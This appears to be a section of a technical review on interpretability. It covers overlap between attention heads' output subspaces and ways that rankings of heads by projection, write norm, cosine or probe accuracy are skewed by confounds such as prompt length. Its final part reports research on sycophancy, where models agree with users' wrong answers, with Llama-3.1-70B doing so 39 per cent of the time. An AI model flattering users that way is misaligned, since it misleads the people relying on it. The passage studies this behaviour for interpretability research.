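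Wang and colleagues found the same gap between attention and MLP outputs in GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. In some cases, though, the residual stream had a lower effective rank than the attention outputs. In Qwen3-4B the stream's effective rank was 990, compared with 1,122 for the attention outputs, and the stream's was also lower in Qwen3-8B on program code.

Effective rank measures spread, whether or not the model uses it, so the researchers also tested how many directions the model needs. They kept only the directions with the largest spread, deleted the rest of the output, and measured how well the model predicted the next token. On their scale, zero per cent is the performance with the whole output set to zero and 100 per cent is the performance of the intact model. Recovering over 99 per cent took 39.1 per cent of the dimensions for attention outputs, 95.3 per cent for MLP outputs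 and 96.9 per cent for the residual stream.

The low rank could come from the heads' short vectors or from the output matrix W_O that maps them into the stream. Let z be the short vectors of all heads in the layer, placed end to end, and e a direction of length one in the stream. The variance of the output along e is

Var(z · v̂) × ‖v‖², where v = W_Oᵀe

and v̂ is v rescaled to length one. The left factor measures how much the short vectors vary, and the right factor how strongly W_O amplifies that variation. Using this split, Wang and colleagues found that W_O squeezes the outputs into fewer dimensions than the short vectors occupy, so the collapse is partly a property of the weights.

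Their explanation is that the heads' subspaces overlap, so together they cover fewer dimensions of the stream than the sum of their individual dimensions. They offer this as an intuition and did not test it by comparing heads. The layer's low effective rank could also arise without any overlap. If 32 heads wrote into separate subspaces, and each had an effective rank of 79 instead of the full 128, the layer's effective rank would be 32 × 79 = 2,528, very close to the measured value.

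### Measuring overlap with principal angles

The overlap between the subspaces two heads write into is usually measured with principal angles. For example, two different planes through the same point in three-dimensional space meet in a line. Both planes contain the direction of that line, so the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other is zero. This is the first principal angle. The second is the smallest angle between two directions perpendicular to the line, one in each plane, and it equals the tilt between the planes. A floor and a wall therefore have principal angles of 0 and 90 degrees. For larger subspaces, the procedure continues until there is one angle for each dimension.

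Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, combine the angles into a single number:

PK = Σ_i cos²θ_i

The Projection Kernel (PK) counts the dimensions two subspaces share and gives partial credit for directions that align imperfectly. The floor and the wall share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular, so they score 1 + 0 = 1. Two planes tilted by 60 degrees score 1.25, and two identical planes score 2. Two planes in three dimensions always score at least 1, because 2 + 2 is more than 3 and so they must share a direction.

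In GPT-2 small, the score for a pair of heads can range from 0 to 64. Two subspaces with random orientations score 64²/768, or about 5.3, on average. The average over all pairs of the 144 heads is lowest when the heads together cover every direction of the residual stream equally, and even then it is 64 × (12 − 1)/143, or about 4.9. Lack of room alone would therefore produce a score near 5, and only the excess needs another explanation.

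Heads' output subspaces overlap somewhat more than random subspaces would. Yamagiwa and colleagues report a mean score of 7.65 over all pairs of heads, but this figure pools comparisons between output weights with comparisons between query, key and value weights. For output weights alone, they report scores far from those of random subspaces. However, the random scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.11, so even a modest excess is many standard deviations from their mean, and the researchers advise caution about significance tests for this reason. They also found that heads in the same layer share more of their output subspaces in early layers than in late ones. Dimension counting can't explain this, since there are enough dimensions for all the heads in a single layer to write into completely separate subspaces.

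The PK depends only on directions in the weights, so a direction that a head can write along only very weakly counts as much as the one it uses most.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also asked whether heads with the same function have similar output subspaces. They used 36 heads with established labels, most of them from earlier work on how GPT-2 small chooses the right name to complete a sentence. For each class, the table gives the probability that a pair of heads from the class overlaps more than a randomly chosen other pair. A value of 0.5 would mean class membership makes no difference.

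| Class of heads | What they do | Pairs | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of a name | 1 | 0.997 |
| Previous-token heads | Attend to the token just before | 45 | 0.914 |
| S-inhibition heads | Steer name movers away from the repeated name | 6 | 0.910 |
| Induction heads | Find what followed a token last time | 15 | 0.842 |
| Name movers | Copy a name to the output | 3 | 0.712 |
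| Duplicate-token heads | Attend to an earlier copy of the token | 3 | 0.562 |
| Backup name movers | Take over when name movers fail | 28 | 0.332 |

Previous-token and induction heads provide the best evidence that heads with the same function share output directions, because those classes contain enough pairs for a meaningful comparison. Pairs of backup name movers overlap less than most pairs of heads, although their functions are similar. Depth may account for part of this pattern, since the previous-token heads are in layers 2 to 6 and the backup name movers are in layers 9 to 11, where output subspaces generally overlap less. The three models in the study all have fewer than a billion parameters.

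### Evidence against heavy sharing

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, reached a different result in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The model's stream has 768 dimensions and each head writes into 128 of them, so a layer's six heads could divide the stream exactly. They compared five heads in the second layer that are all at least weakly involved in attending to the previous token.

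Bushnaq and colleagues compared heads by how strongly they write in each direction. They weighted each head's combined value and output matrix by how much the stream varies along each direction the head reads. From the weighted matrix W they formed W Wᵀ, which represents the directions and strengths of the head's output as an ellipsoid. The similarity of two heads is the cosine between these matrices, treated as long lists of numbers. It equals one if the ellipsoids have the same shape and orientation, and zero if the heads write in perpendicular subspaces. Without the weighting, random matrices of this size have an expected similarity of 0.1427. For the weighted version, they estimated the random level by simulation.

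The overlap between the heads' write subspaces was close to the random level or slightly above it. Strong directions dominate this measure, so a heavily used shared direction should have raised it noticeably. The result is therefore evidence against heavy sharing, though only for one layer of one small model. Overlap at the random level still involves some sharing, even though these heads had room to share none. Two random 128-dimensional subspaces in a 768-dimensional stream overlap by the equivalent of about 21 dimensions.

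The overlap also depends on the text. On data restricted to places where the model's attention responds to punctuation, line breaks and similar boundaries, the heads wrote into somewhat more similar subspaces than random matrices would.

The same work contains evidence for sharing on a finer scale. Bushnaq and colleagues split each weight matrix into many simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. Many pieces of W_O span several heads, and two heads that use the same piece write along the same direction in the stream. A few such directions would hardly change an average over whole subspaces, since even a perfectly shared direction can add at most 1 to a PK of about 21. They could still strongly affect a head ranking if the two sets of prompts happen to differ along them.

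It isn't clear whether the disagreement with the results on GPT-2 small comes from using different models or different measures. Yamagiwa and colleagues treated all directions in the weights equally, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues weighted them by strength and by the data.

### What might fill a shared subspace

Copying is the cause with the most direct support. If a head's product W_O^h W_V^h maps a feature's direction f approximately onto itself, the head writes f whenever it attends to a token that carries f. Any number of heads can do this, even if they follow different rules for where to attend. Luger and colleagues found such heads in Claude Haiku 3.5. One of them attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", because the words rhyme, and promotes another line break. An ordinary induction head attends by matching identical tokens, but it copies in the same way. A third head,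 which earlier work had linked to multiple-choice questions, also copies whatever content the attended token carries.

These case studies don't measure how much of any shared subspace copying accounts for. Luger and colleagues also suspect that some features are spread across several heads and can be understood only by looking at those heads together, but they say they have "no confirmed example in a real LLM".

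Heads may also write into the same subspace because they supply information to the same later head, and so must write where that head reads. In GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues found large overlaps between the output subspaces of two previous-token heads and the subspaces from which induction heads compute their keys. They also found a head in layer 4 whose value weights read from directions that many earlier heads write into. It attends mostly to its own position, so it could collect those outputs and pass them on. They measured these overlaps, but the idea that shared readers caused them is an inference.

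Under grouped-query attention, heads share value vectors, which may make their outputs rise and fall together, though each head can still write the same content in a different direction. Wang and colleagues found low-rank attention outputs in models with and without grouped-query attention, so the low rank doesn't require it. Their measurement doesn't show whether grouped-query attention adds to the overlap between heads.

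It is plausible that different heads write position into a common subspace, but this remains a conjecture because the evidence concerns where heads attend more than what they write. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, one piece of the query weights and one of the key weights are active on almost every token, and together they direct several heads towards recent tokens. Deleting the query piece sharply reduced this attention in all the heads that had it. These heads therefore share a positional rule for attending, but their write subspaces were close to random.

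Attention to the first token could have a similar effect. In a left-to-right model, the first token can't receive information from any other. If every prompt begins with the same start marker, each head's value vector at that position is the same on every prompt. A head that attends to the start marker when no other token is relevant therefore adds A_1 W_O^h v_1 to the stream, which is a fixed vector scaled by the attention weight A_1. These fixed vectors would create a shared subspace only if they pointed in similar directions across heads. The available evidence is slight. Bushnaq and colleagues list a piece labelled "first token of the sequence" among the pieces of W_O that most closely match one head's output, but a language model wrote the label.

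Finally, heads may add similar constant vectors to the stream on all text. The measurements of Wang and colleagues and of Bushnaq and colleagues don't show whether this happens, because both subtract an average before measuring variation. A constant output cancels out of the class difference Δ_h, but the fixed vector from the first token doesn't if its attention weight A_1 differs between the classes. The weight might differ if the positive prompts were longer and gave each head more tokens to attend to.

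## How does a shared subspace change the order of the heads?

Suppose a researcher is looking for the heads that contribute to truthful answers, and the true statements in the prompt set happen to be longer than the false ones. Some heads write a vector that depends on truth, some write one that depends on length, and many write one that depends on both. The difference-of-means direction d reflects both truth and length, and we can calculate when this changes the order of the heads.

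### Behaviour and nuisance in one score

Let u be a direction of length one that carries the behaviour, and v a direction of length one that carries the nuisance and is perpendicular to u. To keep the algebra simple, assume that every head's class difference lies in the plane of these two directions:

Δ_h = s_h u + n_h v

A researcher who knew u would rank the heads by s_h, but in practice has only d. Since d is the sum of the class differences of all components,

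d = S u + N v

where S and N are the totals of s_h and n_h over the heads, the MLPs and the embedding. Unless N is zero, d tilts away from u towards v, by an angle φ whose tangent is N/S. The projection of head h onto d is then

Δ_h · d̂ = (S s_h + N n_h) / √(S² + N²) = s_h cos φ + n_h sin φ

The factor cos φ is the same for every head, so the first term alone would rank the heads correctly. Any error in the ranking comes from the second term, the contamination.

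Now compare two heads, where head 1 has the larger behaviour component. If S and N are positive, head 2 overtakes it when

(n_2 − n_1) N > (s_1 − s_2) S

Head 2 can therefore offset a weak behaviour component by writing more of the nuisance, and the further d tilts, the less extra nuisance this takes.

The effect is much larger when heads share a nuisance direction. Suppose ten heads each write 0.3 of a nuisance and S is 1.8. If each head uses a separate direction, perpendicular to all the others, its nuisance overlaps only with its own contribution to d, and its contamination is 0.3 × 0.3 / 2.03 = 0.04. If all ten write along the same v, N is 3.0 and each head's nuisance also overlaps with what the other nine wrote, so its contamination is 0.3 × 3.0 / 3.50 = 0.26, about six times as much.

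### Three heads under five scores

Take three invented heads:

Δ_A = 1.0u

Δ_B = 0.2u + 2.0v

Δ_C = 0.6u + 0.3v

Head A carries only the behaviour, head B carries almost only the nuisance, and head C carries some of each. If nothing else contributes, d = 1.8u + 2.3v, which has length 2.92 and lies 52 degrees from u.

| Score | Head A | Head B | Head C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour component alone | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | A, C, B |
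| Projection onto d | 0.62 | 1.70 | 0.61 | B, A, C |
| Write norm | 1.00 | 2.01 | 0.67 | B, A, C |
| Cosine with d | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.90 | C, B, A |
| Probe accuracy (%) | 69.1 | 84.3 | 63.1 | B, A, C |

None of the four usable scores gives the order in the first row.

Only 0.12 of head B's projection of 1.70 comes from the behaviour. Head B also causes most of the tilt. If we left its class difference out of d, the direction would be 1.6u + 0.3v and the order would be A, C, B. Heads A and C are so close that a component elsewhere can change their order. For example, if an MLP added another 0.2v to d, head C would move ahead of head A (0.594 against 0.584) without any change to the heads.

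With these three heads fixed, their order depends only on the angle between d and u. Head B ranks above head C once the angle exceeds 13 degrees, and above head A once it exceeds 22 degrees. Past 53 degrees, head C also ranks above head A, which puts head A, the only pure head, last.

The write norm, √(s_h² + n_h²), doesn't depend on d, so it would put head B first even if d pointed straight along u.

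The cosine with d is highest for the head whose mixture of behaviour and nuisance is most like that of d. Head C lies 27 degrees from u, d lies at 52 degrees and head B at 84, so head C is closest to d and ranks first. Head A ranks last because it contains no nuisance. When d is tilted further from u than a head is, removing some of that head's nuisance lowers its cosine, even if its behaviour component stays the same.

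To calculate probe accuracy, assume that each head's outputs scatter around their class means with a standard deviation of one in every direction. The best linear probe on a head then points along Δ_h, and its accuracy is Φ(‖Δ_h‖/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Because the noise is equal everywhere, ranking the heads by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by write norm. A probe restricted to u would score 69.1 per cent on head A, 54.0 on head B and 61.8 on head C.

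Accuracy does have one advantage over the write norm, which is that it discounts directions in which the outputs vary a great deal within each class. If the standard deviation is σ_u along u and σ_v along v, the best probe's accuracy is Φ(g/2), with

g² = s_h²/σ_u² + n_h²/σ_v²

With σ_u still equal to one, head B falls behind head A when σ_v exceeds 2.04, and behind head C when σ_v exceeds 3.50. Accuracy will partly correct for prompt length if length varies widely among the true statements and among the false ones, but not if nearly all the true statements are long and nearly all the false ones are short.

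### A nuisance correlated with the label

In practice, n_h usually comes from an imbalance between the two sets of prompts. A ranking can also be wrong because heads write constant vectors, a nuisance unrelated to the label adds sampling error, or heads have outputs of different sizes.

Suppose head h adds k_h v to the stream whenever a prompt is long. If a fraction q₊ of the positive prompts and q₋ of the negative prompts are long, then

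n_h = k_h (q₊ − q₋)

In the special case where q₊ = ρ and q₋ = 1 − ρ, the label and nuisance agree on a fraction ρ of the prompts. Then n_h = k_h (2ρ − 1), which is zero at 50 per cent agreement and k_h at 100 per cent. The total N is also proportional to 2ρ − 1, so the product N n_h in the projection score is proportional to (2ρ − 1)². This product is 4 per cent of its maximum at 60 per cent agreement and 64 per cent at 90 per cent agreement.

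If agreement is complete in the three-head example above, head B passes head C in the projection ranking when agreement reaches 71 per cent, and passes head A at 78 per cent. Natural data can easily be that unbalanced. In a public dataset of biographies used in *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026), 85 per cent of the surgeons are men and 91 per cent of the nurses are women.

Probe accuracy is just as vulnerable to a nuisance feature that correlates with the label. If the feature matches the label on a fraction ρ of the prompts, a probe can classify that fraction correctly from a head that carries only the feature, provided the feature is perfectly readable. At ρ = 0.9 that head would score 90 per cent, more than the best truthfulness head that Li and colleagues found in LLaMA-7B.

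The assumption that v is perpendicular to u is optimistic. If the two directions overlap, part of the nuisance lies along u and adds to s_h, which would contaminate even a ranking along the true behaviour direction. In restaurant reviews, Klein found cosines of 0.65 to 0.83 between the directions for sentiment about the service and sentiment about the food.

### Experiments that vary the correlation

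Several groups have trained probes on concepts whose correlation they controlled. Nearly all of this work uses whole-layer activations, so it shows how correlation affects d, but we have to infer the effect on individual heads from the formulas above.

Klein's preprint has the most direct measurements. It uses four pairings of a target with a nuisance, and training sets in which the two agree in 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the texts. After training each probe, Klein changed only the nuisance in texts, for example by swapping the pronouns and first name in a biography, and measured how far the probe's score moved relative to the gap between the two target classes. A shift of zero means that changing the nuisance doesn't affect the score, and a shift of one means that it moves the score as much as changing the target does. The table gives the range of shifts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct among probes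 whose accuracy was close to the best.

| Target and nuisance | 50% agreement | 70% agreement | 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service sentiment, food sentiment | 0.02 to 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.46 to 0.89 |
| Surgeon or nurse, gender | −0.04 to 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.14 | 0.09 to 0.42 |
| Negative product review, first person | −0.01 to 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.11 to 0.25 |
| Negative product review, negation | −0.06 to 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.12 |

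In most of these settings, the nuisance hardly matters at 50 per cent agreement but matters a good deal at 90. Its influence is hard to detect from accuracy. On the biographies, 65 of the 70 standard probes were statistically equivalent to the best one at 90 per cent agreement, yet some were more than four times as sensitive to gender as others. On the restaurant reviews, all the near-best probes had learned the target, since they responded about as strongly as they should when Klein changed the sentiment about the service, but many had also learned the nuisance.

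Klein gives a simple reason why accuracy can't distinguish such probes. Let T be one for positive texts and zero for negative ones, and let N be one when the nuisance is present and zero otherwise. The scores T and T + 0.5N both rank every positive text above every negative one, so both can reach perfect accuracy, but only the second changes with the nuisance.

The product reviews also show that the training set creates the problem. The first person is about equally common in negative and positive reviews (66 and 68 per cent), whereas negation is much more common in negative ones. But when Klein built training sets with 90 per cent agreement, the probes came to depend more on the first person than on negation. A nuisance therefore matters if it differs between the two sets of prompts, even if it has no natural connection with the behaviour.

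We can also check the derivation against an artificial case in the same preprint. Klein generated activations as Tu + Nv plus noise, with u and v of length one. When the directions are perpendicular and agreement is 90 per cent, the difference of means is u + 0.8v, so changing the nuisance should move the score by 0.8 of the class gap. The measured shift was about 0.75. When the nuisance was balanced but the directions overlapped, the shift grew with the overlap while accuracy changed little. Balancing the nuisance helps a head ranking more than a probe here, because the class difference Δ_h then contains no nuisance, even if the probe still responds to it on individual prompts.

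The edits are the weakest part of this evidence. Two language models judged whether each edit changed only what it should, and they accepted 41 per cent of the edits to the restaurant reviews. Filtering out the rejected edits barely changed the rankings of probes, but it did change the size of the shifts on those reviews.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated about 382,000 sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. They repeated some sentences to create a chosen correlation between labels, such as positive sentiment and the domain of science. They trained logistic probes on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and measured how closely each probe's output followed the true label. The probes performed about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5 and worse beyond it, but up to 0.9 they still did better than the sparse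 autoencoders in the comparison.

This result and Klein's use different scales, which makes this one look more reassuring. For two balanced yes-or-no properties, an agreement of ρ corresponds to a correlation of 2ρ − 1, so Klein's 70 per cent agreement is a correlation of 0.4 and 90 per cent is 0.8. In both experiments, the damage is modest below a correlation of about 0.5 and greater above it. The conversion is only approximate for Mueller and colleagues' sentences, since sentiment there has three values and domain has four.

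When two properties always coincide in the training data, the data can't determine which one a probe should use. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) trained probes on texts about male professors and female nurses. In Pythia-70M, the probes relied mostly on gender. In Gemma-2-2B, training with large batches produced probes that barely picked up gender, while smaller batches gave a more even mix. The difference of means has no batch size to set. It weights each property in proportion to how strongly the activations carry it, so the result is repeatable but still mixes the two properties.

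Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe that maximises the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training examples, can use the nuisance even when the behaviour alone is enough for perfect accuracy. If the nuisance also separates the examples closest to a boundary that uses only the behaviour, tilting that boundary slightly towards the nuisance moves it away from all of them. This increases the margin, so training selects the tilted probe. The nuisance needs to correlate with the behaviour only in those closest examples. Under mild conditions, logistic regression without a penalty reaches the same solution when the classes are perfectly separable.

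Kumar and colleagues also created a case similar to head B, in which a representation lacks the concept altogether. They trained text classifiers on data in which the concept never varied, so the classifiers did not need to encode it, and then probed for the concept. When the concept was uncorrelated with the classifier's own task, the probes were right about half the time, as expected. Accuracy rose with the correlation because the probes were detecting features of the task instead. Ranking heads by accuracy would likewise promote a head that did not encode the behaviour.

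In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes to detect concepts in images without using any examples of those concepts. They first trained an ordinary probe for each of 148 concepts, such as "horse", in an image classifier. For "horse", they then collected 50 horseless images that the probe had misclassified as horses, and trained a second probe to distinguish these from other horseless images. When tested on detecting the actual concepts, the second probes averaged 74 per cent accuracy, against 81 for the first. The directions of the two probes had a mean cosine of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet". Part of this similarity arises because the researchers chose the 50 images by their score on the first probe. The second probes' accuracy is still high for probes trained without the concept, which suggests that much of what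 an ordinary horse probe detects is the animal's surroundings, such as fields and fences.

Results for grammar are similar. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) tested probes for a noun's gender and number on sentences where only the probed property had been changed, and concluded that the probes were sensitive to spurious correlations in their training text.

### Constant outputs

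If a head writes the same vector on every prompt, taking the difference between the classes removes that vector, but a score that uses only the positive prompts, such as Su and colleagues' average cosine, still includes it.

Suppose heads A, B and C write their class differences on positive prompts and nothing on negative ones, and a fourth head, D, writes 3v on every prompt. Head D doesn't distinguish the classes, so its class difference is zero and d stays the same. But its average cosine with d is 0.79, so it ranks above head A, which carries only the behaviour and has an average cosine of 0.62.

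Leaving out negative prompts distorts the ranking more, because the concept vector is then the mean activation on the positive prompts. In the example, this vector is 1.8u + 5.3v, since it now includes head D's constant output. The cosines with it are 0.97 for head B, 0.95 for head D, 0.71 for head C and 0.32 for head A.

A constant output can also lower a good head's score. If head A added 3w to its output on every prompt, where w is perpendicular to both u and v, its average cosine with the original d would fall from 0.62 to 0.19, even though it would distinguish the classes exactly as well as before.

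### A nuisance unrelated to the label

If prompt length has nothing to do with the label, n_h is zero on average over many prompt sets. In any one set, however, the positive prompts will be slightly longer or shorter than the negative ones by chance. With n prompts in each class, the standard deviation of this accidental n_h is

τ_h √(2/n)

where τ_h is the standard deviation of the head's output along v within a class.

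Suppose that length is unrelated to the label in the three-head example, but that head B's output varies along v with a standard deviation of 5, and head C's output varies in step with it at 15 per cent of the size. With 25 prompts per class, a typical chance difference between the classes gives head B an n_h of 1.41, and the projections are 1.10 for head B, 0.74 for head A and 0.59 for head C. With 2,500 prompts per class, the typical chance difference falls to 0.14, and the heads rank in the correct order of A, C, B.

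The errors of different heads aren't independent. Length is a property of the prompt, so an accidental length imbalance between positive and negative prompts affects every head that writes length into the shared direction, and these heads tend to rise in the ranking together. This happens even if the positive prompts are shorter, because N and n_h are then both negative and their product still raises the projection score. Several related heads at the top of a list can therefore look like independent evidence when the same imbalance raised them all.

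Probes that fit a direction to the data also risk overfitting, because activations have so many dimensions that some direction will separate almost any small training set. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that logistic regression separated the training images perfectly for all 148 concepts, with 100 images per concept. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) names high dimensionality as a considerable source of spurious correlations in probing. Testing on held-out prompts exposes spurious correlations that occur only in the training prompts, but not those caused by an imbalance that the held-out prompts share.

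### Differences in output size

Heads also differ in output size, and this changes the order even without a nuisance. If head C were in a late layer and all its outputs were three times as large, its class difference would be 1.8u + 0.9v. It would then rank first by behaviour component alone, ahead of head A, whose behaviour component is 1.0.

Whether this is a distortion depends on what the researcher wants to know. A component after both heads reads both vectors from the same stream, so absolute sizes are the right comparison for it. But the stream usually grows longer with depth, and most models normalise it before each component reads it. If the stream has length 5 where head A writes and length 20 where head C writes, head A's class difference is 20 per cent of the stream's length, and head C's behaviour component is only 9 per cent. The raw sizes would mislead a researcher who wants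 to know which heads specialise in the behaviour.

In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, a preprint on heads said to carry social bias, Alam (2026) deals with this by standardising scores within each layer, subtracting the layer's mean score from each head's score and dividing by the layer's standard deviation. Alam warns that standardising over all layers at once would rank layers instead of heads. However, a layer in which no head matters still has a top head, and that head's standardised score may be as high as that of the best head in an important layer. Standardising within layers also does not affect the nuisance. If heads A and B are in the same layer, their order stays the same.

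Pandey ranks heads by write norm without adjusting for size, then compares the effects of the selected heads with those of random heads whose output matrices have the same norm. This tests whether large weights explain the effects, but it doesn't show what the heads write.

### Why more data cures only sampling error

As the number of prompts grows, each head's measured class difference settles at

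s_h u + k_h (q₊ − q₋) v

The accidental part shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the part due to a real imbalance stays, because new prompts from the same source have the same imbalance. An average over positive prompts also converges to a value that includes the constant output, and the size of a head's output doesn't depend on the number of prompts. With more data, the ranking more consistently produces the same wrong order. Correcting it requires different prompts, a different score or removing the nuisance direction, which a later section covers.

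Alam's study shows this in a ranking of real heads. It examines a method that asks a model which of two social groups is, for example, more trustworthy. The method labels the response unfair if the model picks a group and fair if it declines. It then scores each head on both sets of responses by how strongly the head writes along a reference direction, and selects the heads that score high only on the unfair set. Alam applied the method to 4-bit versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 60 questions. The head scores were highly repeatable, with a split-half reliability (which compares scores from two halves of the data) of about 0.95, so sampling error was a minor concern.

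But unfair responses were usually short and fair ones long. When Alam ignored fairness and scored the heads by comparing long with short responses, the resulting length map correlated with the fairness map at −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama. Response length seemed to be the obvious confound, and several further correlational checks supported this explanation.

Alam then separated length from fairness by asking the model the same questions under four prompts. Two of the prompts were new, one asking for a detailed answer and the other for one short sentence. The ten selected heads stayed the same. Pooled over the four prompts, their score still correlated strongly with length (−0.758). Within individual prompts, the correlation with length ranged from −0.68 to +0.22, while the correlation with the unfair label was always positive, between 0.39 and 0.78. Under the one-sentence prompt, length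 explained only 1 per cent of the variation in the score, but this is weak evidence on its own because those answers were all about ten tokens long. The change in the sign of the length correlation across prompts is stronger evidence against the heads tracking length.

The choice of prompt, out of four, explained 64 per cent of the variation in the score, compared with 43 per cent for length and 27 per cent for the label. Under the one-sentence prompt, the label matched the presence of a group's name in the answer in 59 of 60 cases, partly because the labelling rule looks for that name. So a head that responds to the word "women" would get almost the same score as a head that responds to an unfair choice. Asking 6,000 questions instead of 60 would reduce the error in both scores but would not separate the two heads.

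## What does it mean when the same heads rank highest for different behaviours?

A head that ranks first for one behaviour may also rank first for others. To compare two rankings, researchers usually take the top K heads for each behaviour and count how many appear in both lists. A large overlap could mean that the behaviours share a mechanism, with the same heads doing the same job in both. It could also mean that the score favours heads that have large outputs or are needed for almost every task, in which case the lists would overlap for nearly any two behaviours.

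Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) give a good example of a shared mechanism in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They traced how GPT-2 medium completes a sentence with the right one of two names, and how it answers a question about the colour of an object on a table. The two circuits contained 32 different heads in total, and 25 of these belonged to both. In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word and late heads copy a word from the prompt. The circuits differ mainly in the middle heads, which direct the copying. When the researchers adjusted four of these middle heads to make the colour circuit behave more like the name circuit, accuracy on the colour questions rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent. However, they note that a circuit for choosing a number greater than a given one shares essentially no heads with the name circuit in GPT-2 small.

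Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found overlap that seems to be generic. They used two automated methods to select the most important components for six tasks in five models, counting each head and each whole MLP as a component. With one method, the sets for two different tasks had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56, although the tasks ranged from addition to science questions. Disabling another task's set lowered accuracy almost as much as disabling the task's own set, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. Most of the overlap came from MLPs, so the study is weaker evidence about heads than its headline result suggests. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, three of them heads, and one of those heads attended mainly to the start marker. The two methods' sets for the *same* task had a similarity of only 0.23, so the choice of method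 changed the set more than the choice of task did.

### How much overlap chance produces

Suppose that a model has N heads and that two rankings are unrelated. Each of the K heads in the second list then has a probability of K/N of being in the first, so the expected number of shared heads is

K × K/N = K²/N

In a model with 1,024 heads, two unrelated lists of 32 heads share one head on average, and they share five or more in fewer than one case in 200. For three unrelated lists of K heads in a model with N heads, the expected number common to all three is K³/N², or about 0.03 here.

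Ratios of observed overlap to chance overlap are hard to compare across models. If each list contains the top K of a model's N heads, and K is about √N, the largest possible ratio is also about √N, so it grows with the number of heads. Sharing 13 of 15 heads in a model with 208 heads is 12 times chance, while sharing 48 of 72 in a model with 5,120 heads is 47 times chance, even though the second pair of lists shares a smaller fraction of its heads.

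The formula also assumes that every head is equally likely to make the list. If both scores favour the last quarter of the layers, the two lists of 32 come from only 256 heads and share 32²/256 = 4 heads by chance.

### The same heads for sycophancy and false statements

In a preprint, Pandey made the most extensive comparison of this kind, covering twelve models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters from five labs. Pandey ranked heads by write norm, the length of a head's class difference, for two contrasts. In the sycophancy contrast, a user states an answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?". The stated answer is wrong in the positive prompts and right in the negative ones. In the "factual lying" contrast, the prompt asks whether a statement is true or false, and the statement is false in the positive prompts. The two contrasts use different questions.

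With K set to √N, 40 to 87 per cent of the top heads appeared in both lists, with a median of 67 per cent. The table shows the six models for which Pandey also compared the directions of the class differences in each head.

| Model | Heads | Shared top heads | Rank correlation, all heads | Cosine, top 20 heads: mean | Cosine, top 20 heads: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 13 of 15 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.59 to 0.90 |
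| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 11 of 19 | 0.88 | 0.55 | −0.07 to 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 21 of 32 | 0.88 | 0.44 | −0.18 to 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 25 of 34 | 0.96 | 0.43 | −0.27 to 0.80 |
| Phi-4 | 1,600 | 16 of 40 | 0.80 | 0.56 | −0.13 to 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,560 | 30 of 51 | 0.85 | 0.52 | −0.03 to 0.91 |

Pandey concludes that models register a user's error with the same heads that register any false statement, and then agree with the user anyway. The design supports the first claim better than the second. In both contrasts, the positive prompts contain a wrong answer and the negative prompts a right one, and neither contrast depends on what the model replies. A model that always corrected its users could therefore produce the same ranking as one that always agreed with them. The overlap is evidence that the same heads respond to wrong answers in two formats, but it does not establish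 that sycophancy and lying share a mechanism.

Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B have the same base weights but different later training. The older version agreed with mistaken users 39 per cent of the time and the newer one 3.5 per cent, yet the overlap in top-ranked heads fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72. Pandey takes this to mean that the error signal survives training that suppresses the behaviour. That is plausible, but the result also means that the ranking doesn't track the behaviour.

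Two contrasts can share a confound even when they use different questions. If the wrong answers in a trivia dataset tend to be longer or rarer than the right ones, heads that respond to length or rarity will rank higher for both behaviours. Pandey repeated the analysis on Natural Questions in two models and found nearly identical head scores (a correlation of 0.99). The pattern is therefore not limited to one dataset, though wrong answers could differ from right ones in the same way in both datasets.

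### What the overlap controls rule out

In Gemma-2-2B, Pandey replaced the false-statement contrast with others and recounted the heads shared with sycophancy. A question-answering contrast that still depended on correctness shared 13 of 15 heads. Without the correctness component, the overlap fell to 5 of 15. If ranking by write norm simply selected the heads with the largest outputs, the overlap should have stayed near 13, so output size can't explain all of the overlap.

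Five shared heads is still nearly five times chance. Contrasts based on sentiment and topic, which are unrelated to correctness, gave overlaps of 4 to 7 times chance, or roughly four to eight heads out of 15 in a model of this size. Pandey treats that range as the background level of component reuse. This suggests that about a third to a half of the 13 heads would have appeared for almost any contrast, and that the rest are related to whether answers are right or wrong.

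By the same standard, another of Pandey's results looks weak. A third contrast compares prompts that tell the model to lie with prompts that tell it to be honest. Of the top heads for this contrast, 6 of 15 in Gemma-2-2B and 7 of 26 in Gemma-2-9B were also top heads for sycophancy. These overlaps are 5.5 and 7 times chance, no more than for sentiment or topic. The overlap was much larger in some other models, such as 25 of 34 in Qwen3-8B, but Pandey doesn't give the background level for each model separately.

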